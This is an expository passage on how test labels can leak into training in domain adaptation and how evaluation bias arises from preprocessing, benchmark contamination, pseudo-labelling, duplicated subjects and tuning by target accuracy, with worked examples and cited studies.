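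The result is also useful to the ecologist with a season of unlabelled pictures. Once the model is final, an expert can name the species in 500 randomly chosen pictures. The model's accuracy on those 500 is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole collection, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if the accuracy is 84%. The estimate is unbiased even though the model trained on the same 500 pictures, as long as the expert labels them afterwards.

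### A test with coin flips

The conditional statement does not rule out label leakage when a picture determines its own class, as a clear photograph of a pelican does. In that case pⱼ is 0 or 1, and the statement is true of every model, even one trained on the test set's class labels. A method without label leakage can still be distinguished, because changing the class labels in the test file would leave f unchanged.

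Suppose a fair coin flip decides the class of each of 100 test inputs. A method given only the inputs and domain labels can decorrelate the features, align them, or retrain repeatedly on its own pseudo-labels, but each of its 100 predictions still matches the coin with probability ½. Its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and falls between 40% and 60% in about 96% of cases. A method given the class labels can store them and score 100%.

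Partial leaks are also detectable, because they raise average accuracy above the 50% expected by chance. Suppose 30 of the 100 test pictures also appear in the source data with the same coin-flip labels. A network that memorises its source labels gets those 30 right and, on average, half of the other 70, for an average accuracy of 65%. The overlap breaks the assumption that the source examples were collected independently of the target ones, even though nobody deliberately passed the test labels to the training program.

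A developer can run the same check on real software by replacing the test labels with coin flips everywhere the program could read them, training again from the start, and scoring the predictions against the flips. Without a leak, the average score over twenty repetitions with fresh flips typically differs from 50% by about 1.1 points. The coins should be fair, because shuffling the real Waterbirds test labels instead would leave 78% of them "landbird", and a model that always gives that answer would score 78% without any leak. The check can't detect class information that was already in the pictures or the background labels before the flips.

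Contamination tests for language models don't always distinguish training on test inputs from training on test answers. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on the unlabelled test texts of a news-classification task and another on independent texts. A published contamination test flagged the first copy (p = 0.015) but not the second (p = 0.33), yet the first copy's accuracy on the test texts was not detectably inflated. This is a single task, but it illustrates that a contamination test can flag a model that was not trained on the test answers.

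### This batch or future inputs

A test score can support two claims. The transductive claim is that the model labels this batch with a certain accuracy. The inductive claim is that it will be about as accurate on future inputs from the same target. The formal argument covers only the transductive claim.

The equation above averages only over the pictures in T, so it doesn't measure accuracy on other pictures. The formal definition even allows an algorithm that returns only a list of labels for T, which gives no answer for any other picture. A neural network can label new pictures, but its features were fitted to the backgrounds in T and may suit them better than others. How much its accuracy differs between T and new pictures in practice has to be measured.

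In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) make the same distinction. They consider it safe to train on all the available target data if the goal is only to label those data, but the measured accuracy is then valid only for them. For claims about new data, they recommend splitting the target set, training on one part without labels and scoring the other. They cite eight domain adaptation papers as examples of work in which it is often unclear whether the researchers made such a split.

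A developer could train on 2,897 of the Waterbirds test pictures and hold out the other 2,897. Reporting the accuracy on each half would address both claims. If the accuracies are near 84%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about one percentage point between the halves, so only a larger gap would show that the model does better on pictures it has seen. The accuracy on the held-out half applies only to new pictures of the same kind.

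### Was the information available in time?

Label leakage is one form of leakage, which Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) define in *Leakage in data mining* as introducing information about the "target" that should not legitimately be available to learn from. Here, "target" means the answer to be predicted, not the target domain. Because the definition depends on what is legitimate, it requires the developer to state what the model is for. According to Roth's summary of their scheme in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), the illegitimate information can be in a feature or a training example.

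A practical test of whether a model can legitimately use some information is whether that information would be available when the prediction is due. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, apply this test to a study that predicted hypertension from health records. The model's features included the use of hypertension drugs. A new patient without a diagnosis would not yet have a prescription for these drugs, and if they did, the prediction would be trivial.

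The ecologist's data pass this test because the pictures, the camera numbers and any land-or-water tags all exist before the list of species is due, while the species names do not. A phone app's future photographs fail it because they have not been taken when the model is trained.

Using target inputs can be illegitimate, even without class labels, if those inputs would not yet be available when the prediction is due. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) concerns predictions of students' final results from their activity in online courses. If a warning is due on day 14, the model may use only records from the first 14 days. Computing preprocessing statistics from the full dataset breaks this rule because the statistics include later activity. The ecologist would make the same mistake by training a model on the whole season's pictures and reporting its accuracy as if it had produced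 a species count every evening. There would be no label leakage, but the reported accuracy would be for a model that could not have existed on those evenings.

### A taxonomy that depends on the goal

Apicella and colleagues sort leakage by where it enters the work. *Data-induced leakage* is already in the dataset when training begins, for example in a feature that encodes the class. *Preprocessing-related leakage* comes from steps such as rescaling features or filling in missing values before the training and evaluation data have been separated. *Split-related leakage* comes from the way the data are divided. Apicella and colleagues then ask which cases remain a problem in transductive and transfer learning, the wider field that includes domain adaptation. Their verdicts depend on the goal:

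| Family | Example | Only the given target inputs matter | New target inputs matter too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-induced | A feature encodes the class | Leakage | Leakage |
| Data-induced | Artificial examples made from training and test data together | Safe | Leakage |
| Preprocessing-related | Rescaling by the mean of all inputs | Safe | Leakage if the scored inputs contributed to the mean |
| Preprocessing-related | Constructing features with the help of test class labels | Leakage | Leakage |
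| Split-related | Passages from one document in both the labelled and unlabelled data | Leakage if the task assumes independent passages | Leakage if new passages come from other documents |
| Split-related | Training on the whole target set without labels | Safe | Leakage if the same set provides the score |

In their example of a feature that encodes the class, a library wants to sort its books by genre. The task is transductive because every book is already in the catalogue. But the catalogue also includes shelf codes, and the codes for mysteries always begin with "MYS", so a model can infer the genre from the code. A librarian had to know a book's genre to shelve it this way, so the code is available only because someone had already supplied the label.

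Creating artificial examples from test data, which was judged "safe", can leak labels. SMOTE, a common method, picks an example from the rarer class and creates a new one between it and a near neighbour. Applying it to test data requires knowing which test examples belong to the rarer class, so their class labels influence training. Creating artificial examples from test data is safe only if the method doesn't use those labels.

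Apicella and colleagues are stricter about common spatial patterns, a method for brain recordings that builds filters from how the signals vary within each class. They count it as leakage if the target recordings contribute to the filters, even without their class labels, because the filters then adapt to the evaluation data and inflate performance. By the formal argument, this is not label leakage, and the accuracy on those recordings is genuine. The inflation they describe is in the estimate of how well the filters would work on other recordings.

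Kapoor and Narayanan are generally stricter. One of the eight types of leakage in their taxonomy is any preprocessing on the training and test sets together, with or without labels. They argue that the model could learn relationships that would be absent from additional data. This is an objection to the inductive claim, and it suits their subject, which is research that uses a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific finding. Such findings usually concern a wider population than one test set. Their taxonomy also ties leakage to the claim by counting a test set as a source of leakage if it doesn't come from the distribution the claim is about.

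Apicella and colleagues discuss a study of Alzheimer's disease that used about 1,200 brain scans from 340 patients. Accuracy was about 8% higher when scans of the same patient could fall into both the training and test sets than when the researchers separated the patients. The higher figure might be relevant to a claim about new scans of known patients, but not to one about new patients.

### An easier task needs its own comparison

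Even without leakage, a method that saw the target inputs has an advantage over one that did not. Suppose that in the numerical example the target camera adds 2 to every measurement x. The sign of x then classifies nearly all waterbirds correctly but only 16% of landbirds, so overall accuracy falls from 84% to 58%. A developer with the target inputs can subtract their average, which is 2, and return to 84%. Both accuracies are correct, and neither method used a class label from the target. But the 26-point difference comes from access to the target inputs, so it doesn't show that one method has a better learning algorithm.

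Apicella and colleagues simulated a similar shift. Accuracy fell as the shift grew when they rescaled the features using only the training data, but stayed stable when they used all the data. They call the stable accuracy artificial, which is right if the model will later be used on data with a different shift whose inputs aren't available in advance. But the improvement on the current batch is real, and it is what domain adaptation is meant to achieve.

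The same advantage appears in text classification. *Transductive Learning for Textual Few-Shot Classification in API-based Embedding Models* (2023) notes that, in computer vision, transductive methods substantially outperform inductive ones by using the statistics of the test batch. Dubey found that further training on unlabelled text from the task, independent of the test set, raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Using the test set's own text instead made no consistent difference, so the advantage on those tasks came from having unlabelled text of the right kind.

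Researchers disagree about whether using test inputs is fair, as Dubey documents. The text benchmark RAFT encourages participants to train on its unlabelled test examples. A standard statistics textbook by Hastie and colleagues allows selecting the most variable features on all the data before cross-validation, because the selection ignores the class labels. Gururangan and colleagues, however, qualified a rival's higher score on film reviews by noting that the rival had trained word representations on the test set.

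The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) resolves this by treating the available information as part of the task. A developer who trains on unlabelled target inputs, or even looks at them to choose settings, is doing domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. The results should be compared with those of other methods that had the same information. By this standard, a paper could involve "information leakage" if it describes its task wrongly, even if it uses no test labels.

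The easier task is the one the ecologist actually faces, so withholding the season's pictures from a method to make the comparison fair would only make its predictions worse. The objection matters more when someone uses a benchmark to decide which method or model is better in general. Dubey gives the example of two language models, one of which has trained on the benchmark's unlabelled test text. If that training helps only with text like the benchmark's, the model's higher score doesn't indicate that it will do better on real tasks.

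A fair report therefore lists what each method received: source class labels, target inputs, background labels and any target class labels. If decorrelation scores higher than alignment, for example, the background labels could account for part of the difference. Comparing decorrelation with a conventionally trained network still shows how much the target inputs and background labels help in combination, but testing whether decorrelation uses them well requires a comparison with another method that receives the same inputs and labels.

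## Can seeing the test inputs still distort the measured accuracy?

A method that trains on target inputs without their class labels gets a valid score for those inputs, but that score can overestimate or underestimate accuracy on new ones. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing all the data without class labels before cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part of the data and scoring the rest) can bias the estimate substantially. The statistics textbook by Hastie and colleagues had argued that selecting features this way "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

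### Seen inputs and new inputs

Moscovich and Rosset study a procedure with two steps. The first learns a transformation T from the inputs of n training examples and m validation examples, without using any answers. The second trains a predictor on the transformed training examples and their answers. The validation examples, which the analyst holds back for scoring, play the role of the target inputs, although here they come from the same distribution as the training data. The bias is

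bias = E[error on the validation examples − error on new examples],

where E denotes the average over random draws of the data. A negative bias makes the predictor look better than it is, and a positive one makes it look worse. If T did not depend on the validation inputs, the bias would be zero.

Their most extreme case uses a T that leaves every input used to fit it unchanged and sets every other input to 0. Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the answer y always equals x. Linear regression learns this rule exactly from two training examples. The validation inputs pass through T unchanged, so the validation error is 0. Every new input becomes 0, so the average squared error on new data is 1, and collecting more data changes neither error.

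Moscovich and Rosset call this transformation pathological, but a large network could behave somewhat like it by memorising its target pictures. Suppose a network in the numerical example used the sign of x for the target pictures it had memorised and predicted "landbird" for everything else. It would be right on 84% of the target set and 50% of new pictures, without having been given any target class labels.

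### Rare categories

The bias also appears with ordinary preprocessing. Analysts often merge categories that have very few examples, because they can't estimate a separate answer for each. Suppose there are C equally common categories, whose average answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. There is one validation example. The predictor returns the average training answer for a category, or 0 if the category is rare. A category is rare if it has fewer than two examples in the training and validation data combined.

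The bias comes from categories with exactly one training example. A validation example from such a category brings the count to two, so the category is not rare and the predictor uses the training answer. A new example from such a category is not counted, so the category usually stays rare and the predictor returns 0. Without noise in the answers, using the training answer gives no error, while predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1. With 20 categories and 20 training examples, the average squared error is 0.36 on the validation example and 0.72 on new ones.

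Noise can reverse the sign. If the answers contain noise with variance σ², relying on a single training answer adds σ² to the average error, while predicting 0 adds 1. The bias in this set-up works out as

bias = (n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ(σ² − 1).

For n = C = 20, this is −0.36 without noise and +0.45 with noise of σ = 1.5. With 100 training examples and no noise, it is only −0.03, because few categories are still rare.

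### Rescaling and selecting features

Another example is the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pulls every coefficient towards zero. Analysts usually rescale each feature to unit variance first, and many compute the variance from all the data. In a simplified, noiseless version that Moscovich and Rosset analyse, the Lasso then moves each coefficient towards zero by up to λσ̂/n in the feature's original units, where λ is the penalty weight and σ̂ is the feature's estimated standard deviation.

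A validation example with an unusually large value raises σ̂, which shrinks the coefficient more. The prediction then multiplies the resulting error by that same large value. For example, a value of 3 in a sample of 20 can raise σ̂ from 1 to about 1.2. If λ/n is 0.1, that feature's contribution to the prediction error rises from 0.30 to 0.36. A new example with the value 3 would not affect σ̂, so the validation error is too high on average. Moscovich and Rosset prove this for the simplified version. In their simulations of the full Lasso, the bias was always upward with 5 features, but not always with 10,000.

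They also tested the textbook's example, choosing the most variable features before a linear regression. The validation error was again too high in their simulations. A feature is more likely to be chosen if the validation examples have extreme values for it, and extreme values magnify the effect of any error in its coefficient. The estimate is therefore wrong even though, as the textbook says, the predictor gains no unfair advantage. In a simplified version with a fixed number of examples, the bias grows without limit as the number of candidate features increases.

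The direction of the distortion therefore depends on the procedure and the data. *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, by Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion for biomedical data. According to Moscovich and Rosset's summary, reducing gene measurements to a few combined features using the whole dataset made the error estimates too optimistic, while a standard normalisation procedure had no substantial effect.

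Preprocessing the whole dataset before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset examined 20 papers with cross-validated predictions that appeared in *Science* over 18 months, and judged that seven had done this. It is unknown how much this distorted those papers' results. When Moscovich and Rosset used cross-validation to choose the Lasso's penalty weight, rescaling on all the data produced only slightly worse models.

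### Why more data usually helps

In the rare-category, Lasso and feature-selection examples, the bias tends to zero as the training set grows and everything else stays fixed. One validation input has less and less influence on an average or a variance, so the fitted transformation approaches one that doesn't depend on the sample. Moscovich and Rosset express this through *stability*. Let γ be the most that the loss on any example can change when one data point is replaced, and let L be the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between validation error and error on new data is at most a constant times

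γ log(n + m) log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/m).

The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is small if no single data point has much influence. The pathological transformation fails this condition at any sample size, because removing an input from the set used to fit it completely changes how it transforms that input.

Decorrelation in the numerical example is stable in this sense. Suppose the developer estimates the covariance r between x and b by averaging x × b over m target pictures, then classifies by the sign of x − rb. Each picture contributes xb/m to r. Since b² = 1, this contribution subtracts x/m from the picture's own score, so the score equals (1 − 1/m)(x − r′b), where r′ is the average over the other m − 1 pictures. This has the same sign as x − r′b, so including a picture in the estimate doesn't change its own classification. Accuracy on the m pictures used for adaptation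 therefore equals the accuracy on new pictures of a rule fitted to m − 1 pictures.

| Target pictures used to estimate r | Accuracy on those pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.1% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 83.9% |

The score on the adapted pictures is slightly too low, but with 100 pictures the gap is only about 0.002 percentage points. This calculation covers a rule with one fitted number. A deep network has millions of parameters and can memorise individual pictures, so its gap has to be measured.

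### Pretraining language models on test text

Dubey measured it for text classification, using 25 tasks that included sorting news by topic and detecting spam. The language models were BERT and the small version of GPT-2. For each task, Dubey repeatedly drew three separate samples: 50 or 100 labelled training texts, a test set of 50 to 500 texts, and an extra set of unlabelled texts of the same size as the test set. Three copies of each model then went through different training:

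1. The first copy learned the task from the labelled texts alone.
2. The second first continued its original word-prediction training on the extra texts, then learned the task.
3. The third first continued its word-prediction training on the test texts, without their labels, then learned the task.

All three copies classified the same test texts. The second copy's accuracy minus the first's is the gain from unlabelled text. The third copy's accuracy minus the second's is the bias from using the test set's own text, so a positive bias means the score is too high. Repeating this 20 to 100 times per task and setting required 81,000 fine-tuned models. The table gives averages over all tasks, in percentage points.

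| Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | BERT gain | BERT bias | GPT-2 gain | GPT-2 bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | −0.39 | 4.4 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 500 | 3.5 | 0.48 | 4.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.2 | −0.08 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | −0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 6.3 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 500 | 6.1 | −0.16 | 3.9 | −0.21 |

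Every setting shows a gain, so the extra training affected the models. The bias, averaged over tasks, stays within half a point of zero and has no consistent sign. Dubey found little evidence that this average hides positive biases on some tasks and negative ones on others. When each task's bias is averaged over the settings, 12 tasks have a positive bias and 13 a negative one, all smaller than one point.

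Dubey gave GPT-2 two passes through the unlabelled text instead of one, in case the models had not trained on the test text for long enough to memorise it. GPT-2's word-prediction loss fell by 20% on average, and its classification accuracy dropped below that of the copy without extra training, a sign of overfitting. The bias remained around zero because overfitting to the test texts lowered accuracy as much as overfitting to independent ones.

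Dubey also tested Mistral 7B, a much larger model, which answered prompts without learning from any labelled examples. Its extra training text consisted of the prompts, including the instructions and class names. This training improved accuracy, but using test prompts gave no detectable advantage over using independent ones. The same was true when Dubey joined several texts into one long training sequence.

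These results depend on repeating the random draws. Dubey reanalysed the BERT and GPT-2 results for 100 labelled and 500 unlabelled texts using only one draw per task, as is typical in a benchmark. About 47% of these reanalyses indicated a significant bias in one direction or the other, so a single comparison between adapted and independent inputs is weak evidence about whether the practice is fair.

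The experiment supports the textbook's conclusion for word-prediction training on short texts, but it did not test methods that train a model on its own predicted classes. The models also trained on the test text after their initial training, whereas benchmark questions can be in a language model's training data from the start.

### Benchmark questions without their answers

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of exposure to test data during initial training, using machine translation, where the input is the original text and the answer is a reference translation. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (pieces of words), after removing the test examples they found in the training data, about 10% of the total. They then added test examples from a 2023 translation competition to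 the training of copies of each model. Some copies received only the original texts, some only the reference translations, and some both as pairs. The number of repetitions ranged from 1 to 100.

The score was BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on pairs raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points. To separate memorisation from real improvement, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on clean examples from the 2024 competition. After training on pairs, the average improvement was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the clean one. After training on only the original texts, the difference between the two tests was negligible, and extra repetitions did not consistently increase the scores.

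Each condition had only one starting point and one ordering of the data, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. The damage from pairs also grew with model size, and larger models might gain more from the inputs alone.

Test inputs and answers can still inflate scores when they appear separately in the training data. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the original texts and their translations at unrelated points in training, scores rose more than with the translations alone. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) also emphasises the answers. It compares two language models, Bloomz and Llama, on FLORES, a benchmark with the same sentences in many languages, and attributes Bloomz's inflated scores to memorised text in the output language, not the input language. Scores were inflated even for some translations from Ewe and Māori, which Bloomz does not support.

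Test questions without their answers may be uncommon in text from the internet. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a search tool to look for benchmark questions in very large text collections. In a large majority of the contaminated cases, the collection contained the question together with its correct answer. The paper warns that questions alone could also inflate scores, but a search for matching text can't measure that effect. A developer who finds test questions in a training collection should therefore look for the answers before treating the overlap as harmless.

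### When accuracy is lower on the adapted inputs

Methods that train on their own predictions can distort the score more directly. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a recent version for language models, called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each unlabelled test question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards every answer that matches it. *TTRL* reports results close to those from training on the same questions with their correct answers.

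The procedure can also make a model worse on particular questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, if a wrong answer is the most popular, training rewards it and its share of the votes grows from round to round. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the errors into chance variation from sampling only a limited number of answers and the model's bias towards a wrong answer.

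Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority is right with probability 68% among 5 sampled answers and about 90% among 41. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the same increase in samples lowers the probability of a correct majority from 32% to about 10%. More sampling reduces chance variation, but it also makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the model prefers the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues note that such a preference generally can't be identified without outside supervision. After training, the model may give the wrong answer to that question nearly every time, even if it still does reasonably well on similar questions it hasn't trained on.

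Image classifiers show the same pattern. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation by Mitigating Common-Class Bias*, used 50% of the target pictures for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They compared accuracy on the unlabelled training pictures with accuracy on the test pictures. The table averages over five settings that differ in how the source and target classes overlap. DomainNet-126 contains 126 kinds of object in four visual styles.

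| Method | Office-Home, adapted pictures | Office-Home, new pictures | DomainNet-126, adapted pictures | DomainNet-126, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAC | 63.3% | 64.4% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| PAC | 64.7% | 64.8% | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| AdaMatch | 66.4% | 67.6% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 69.9% | 70.7% | 68.2% | 68.6% |

On Office-Home, all four methods did worse on the pictures they had trained on than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the networks memorising wrong pseudo-labels for individual pictures. A network can repeat these errors on the pictures it has memorised, but it has to rely on more general features for new ones. The largest gap was for CDAC when source and target shared only some of their classes, with 52.8% accuracy on the pictures it had trained on and 56.3% on new ones.

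On DomainNet-126, the gaps were at most 0.4 points and went in both directions. Repeated runs of the same setting often varied by half a point or more, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. All four methods also received a few target class labels, so the comparison does not test unlabelled adaptation alone.

### Dividing the target inputs

Published scores often cover only the images a model adapted to. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023), a survey, reports that classical work on domain adaptation mostly scores methods on the inputs they adapted to, while segmentation work prefers held-out inputs. The choice often depends on whether the dataset has an official split. *CoSDA* (2023) notes that Office-Home, Office-31 and VisDA have no official split of the target images, so most methods adapt to all of them and are scored on the same ones. DomainNet and WILDS have official splits, and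 *CoSDA* treats results on held-out images as the more practical measure.

A developer can split any target set in the way Apicella and colleagues recommend:

1. Before any preprocessing, divide the target inputs at random into parts A and B.
2. Use only part A for adaptation, including every average, variance and feature selection that draws on target inputs.
3. Fix the model and its preprocessing, then apply both unchanged to part B.
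4. Reveal the class labels for scoring and report the accuracy on A and on B separately.

The pictures in part B have to be new in the same way that the pictures in actual use will be. If the ecologist plans to move the cameras, part B should consist of all the pictures from certain cameras, because a random division would put pictures of the same scenes in both parts.

Small gaps are hard to detect this way because one part may contain easier pictures. At an accuracy of about 84%, a one-point gap is twice its standard error only if each part has about 10,800 labelled pictures. In a more sensitive crossed design, the developer trains one model with A as its unlabelled inputs and a second with B, then tests both on all the pictures. Each picture is then classified by one model that adapted to it and one that did not, so differences in difficulty between the parts cancel.

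Suppose, for example, that exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of the 5,794 Waterbirds test pictures. The standard error of the gap between their accuracies is then about 0.26 points, compared with 0.96 points for a single model scored on two halves. The 0.26 figure leaves out the randomness of training, so the developer should repeat the procedure with several random divisions, as Dubey did. For the ecologist's final list of species, the developer can then adapt a last model to all the target pictures and use the held-out accuracies to estimate accuracy on future pictures.

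## By what routes can test labels still influence training?

Holding back some target inputs shows how well a model does on new images, but it does not keep the target's class labels out of training. Even if the program never opens the label file, class information can enter through the domain labels, how the target images were collected, labelled copies of those images, or a developer who chose the settings by their target accuracy.

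### Domain labels that give away the class

If two classes are equally common, specifying the class takes 1 bit of information. If 95% of the pictures in one domain show waterbirds, knowing the domain leaves −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the domain label supplies the other 0.71. At 80% waterbirds, it would supply 0.28 bits.

Whether this is leakage depends on where the label came from. A camera number exists before anyone has looked at the pictures. If the camera stands beside a pond and mostly photographs ducks, a model may use its number to predict ducks, although this correlation will no longer hold when the ecologist moves the camera. If a biologist looks at the pictures and then names their folder "heron survey", the name contains part of the biologist's answer. The two labels can have identical statistics, so the developer has to find out who made the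 label, when, and what they could see.

A leak can lower a score as well as raise it. In the numerical example, suppose a tag matches the class in 95% of pictures in both source and target, whatever the background. A classifier that combines x with this tag reaches 96% on the target, compared with the 84% possible without it. If a decorrelation penalty is applied to the tag instead, target accuracy falls to 50%, because the tag covaries with x but not with b, so the penalty removes x and leaves the background.

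In the extreme case, as in the version of Waterbirds whose target is only waterbirds on land, the word "target" gives away every answer.

The developer can check whether domain labels reveal the class by waiting until the model is final, then predicting each picture's class from the most common class among the other pictures with the same domain label. If this does much better than always guessing the most common class overall, the origin of the label needs checking. The prediction must exclude the picture itself, because otherwise a camera with a single picture would appear to predict the class perfectly. The developer can prevent the leak by using metadata recorded before anyone identified the species, or by having people tag scenes with the animal masked out.

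### Target sets that someone selected by class

Pictures described as unlabelled often come from a labelled collection. Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2019), in *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction*, point out that the builders of two popular benchmarks, DomainNet and VisDA-2017, chose target images of the classes to be predicted and then removed the labels. For VisDA-2017, the builders also cropped each photograph to the labelled object. Tejankar and Pirsiavash call this a form of weak supervision. It ensures that every picture shows exactly one of the known classes, which entropy minimisation assumes when it makes every prediction more confident.

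They tested how much this matters by adding all the uncropped training photographs from the original collection, MS-COCO, to the unlabelled VisDA-2017 images. These photographs include many objects outside the 12 classes. Their own method learns the source classes while predicting how far each target picture has been rotated, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's predictions on the target pictures.

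| Method | Selected target images | With unselected images added |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Rotation prediction | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Rotation prediction with entropy minimisation and a smoothness penalty | 76.7% | 68.7% |
| BSP+CDAN, an adversarial method | 75.9% | 68.6% |
| DTA, a method with up to five losses | 81.1% | 71.8% |

DTA's lead over plain rotation prediction shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3. All the methods still beat training on the source alone, so selection accounts for part of their gains but not all. The experiment changed both the cropping and the range of objects, so it can't separate their effects. A second experiment, on DomainNet, changed the range of objects without cropping by drawing unlabelled images from all 345 categories instead of the 126 to be predicted. With three labelled target images per class, entropy minimisation fell from 66.6%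 to 60.4%, while rotation prediction fell only from 65.1% to 64.9%.

Balancing the target by class also leaks information. If a camera adds 2 to every x, for example, subtracting the average restores 84% accuracy only when the two classes are equally common, which balancing guarantees. If only 20% of the birds at the site are waterbirds, the average is 1.4, so the correction is too small and accuracy is 71%, lower than the 80% from always answering "landbird".

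In Waterbirds, test labels can influence training more subtly, through the design of the test set. Its builders placed exactly half of the test birds of each class on water, which required knowing every bird's class. A penalty that assumes class and background are unrelated in the target data therefore benefits from the labels, because the builders used them to make that assumption true. The assumption may not hold for an ecologist's pictures.

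Selection is easy to see in the pictures. A season of camera-trap photographs contains empty frames, passing deer and half a wing at the edge of the image, so if every picture in the target set shows a centred bird, someone has selected or cropped them. To avoid this, the developer can collect pictures by a rule that ignores the class, such as taking every picture from certain cameras in certain weeks. If the pictures need cropping, the developer should crop them with the same detection program that will run in actual use.

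### Duplicates and shared subjects

As in the coin-flip test, a network can memorise the answer for any target picture that has a labelled copy in the source data. A near-copy can also leak the label. A camera trap often takes several pictures within a few seconds, and one may end up in the source data and the next in the target data.

People who appear in both the source and target data are harder to spot, because their records in the two sets can look quite different. Apicella and colleagues describe a review of 32 papers that used neural networks to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Leakage of some kind may have affected more than half of the papers, and the review lists this overlap of people as one of the causes.

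When the same person appears in both the training and test data, whether this leaks the label depends on what the label describes. An Alzheimer's diagnosis belongs to the patient, so a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the patient. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) includes a brain-recording task in which each person's first session is the source and the second is the target. The class is the movement the person is imagining, and everyone imagines all four movements, so recognising the person does not reveal the class. However, the scores on that task apply only to new sessions from known people.

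*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) includes two cases that illustrate the precautions. Some patients appear in several of the brain-scan datasets, so Xiong and colleagues keep each patient in only one. The eye data contain two kinds of scan of the same people, one used as the source and the other as the target. This is safe only if the labelled source scans exclude everyone whose target scan is used for scoring. Even the best models reached only 66% to 67% on the eye data, which gives no sign that they were recognising patients.

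File hashes find exact copies, and a nearest-neighbour search on the features of a pretrained network finds most near copies. The search should treat labelled images used for pretraining as source data. The developer can then compare accuracy on target pictures that have a close match in the source with accuracy on those that don't. It is simpler to prevent this overlap than to detect it, by assigning all pictures from the same patient, animal or burst to either the source or the target set before doing anything else.

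### Choosing settings by target accuracy

Every method has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight λ, the learning rate and when to stop training. A developer who tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest target accuracy has used the target's class labels, even if the training program never read them.

When a developer uses test labels to choose which trained model to keep, the labels influence the final model. Apicella and colleagues would still classify this as biased evaluation rather than leakage, because no test information enters the training stage.

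The reported accuracy becomes too high for two reasons. The first is luck. If 100 settings all had a true accuracy of 84% and made unrelated errors, the best score among them would average about 85% on 5,794 pictures and about 93% on 100 pictures. Real models make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect. The second is a real improvement that would be unavailable in practice, because someone without target labels would not know which setting to choose.

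Choosing models with target labels has long been common practice. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of the 35, the code used all the target labels to select models. In six papers, the stated method was one of three label-free procedures, but the code for five of them used target labels, so reading the paper is not enough to detect this route.

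*Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) had already warned that such tuning biases the reported accuracy, and *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) suggested reading the results as an upper bound. The practice has continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares its own results, chosen without labels, with rival results that were all chosen by target accuracy.

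One reason is convenience, since benchmark targets come with labels. Another is that the methods need careful tuning. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that adversarial alignment can fail badly in image segmentation when its loss has the wrong weight. The usual alternative, accuracy on held-out source data, is a poor guide when the domains differ and an even worse one for background correlations. In the numerical example, source accuracy is highest with no penalty, so a developer who tunes λ this way will set it to zero, which turns the method off.

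### Scores that need no target labels

Several procedures try to estimate which model will do best on the target without its class labels.

*Importance-weighted validation* estimates target accuracy from labelled source pictures, giving more weight to those that resemble target pictures. Each picture's weight is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. The estimate is correct if any given input has the same class probabilities in both domains. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kaichao You, Ximei Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced *deep embedded validation* (DEV), which computes the weights from each model's own features and adds a correction to reduce random variation in the estimate.

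*Reverse validation*, also called circular validation, uses the adapted model to label the target data. It then trains a second model on those labels, treating the source data as the unlabelled target, and measures the second model's accuracy on the true source labels. This doubles the training time.

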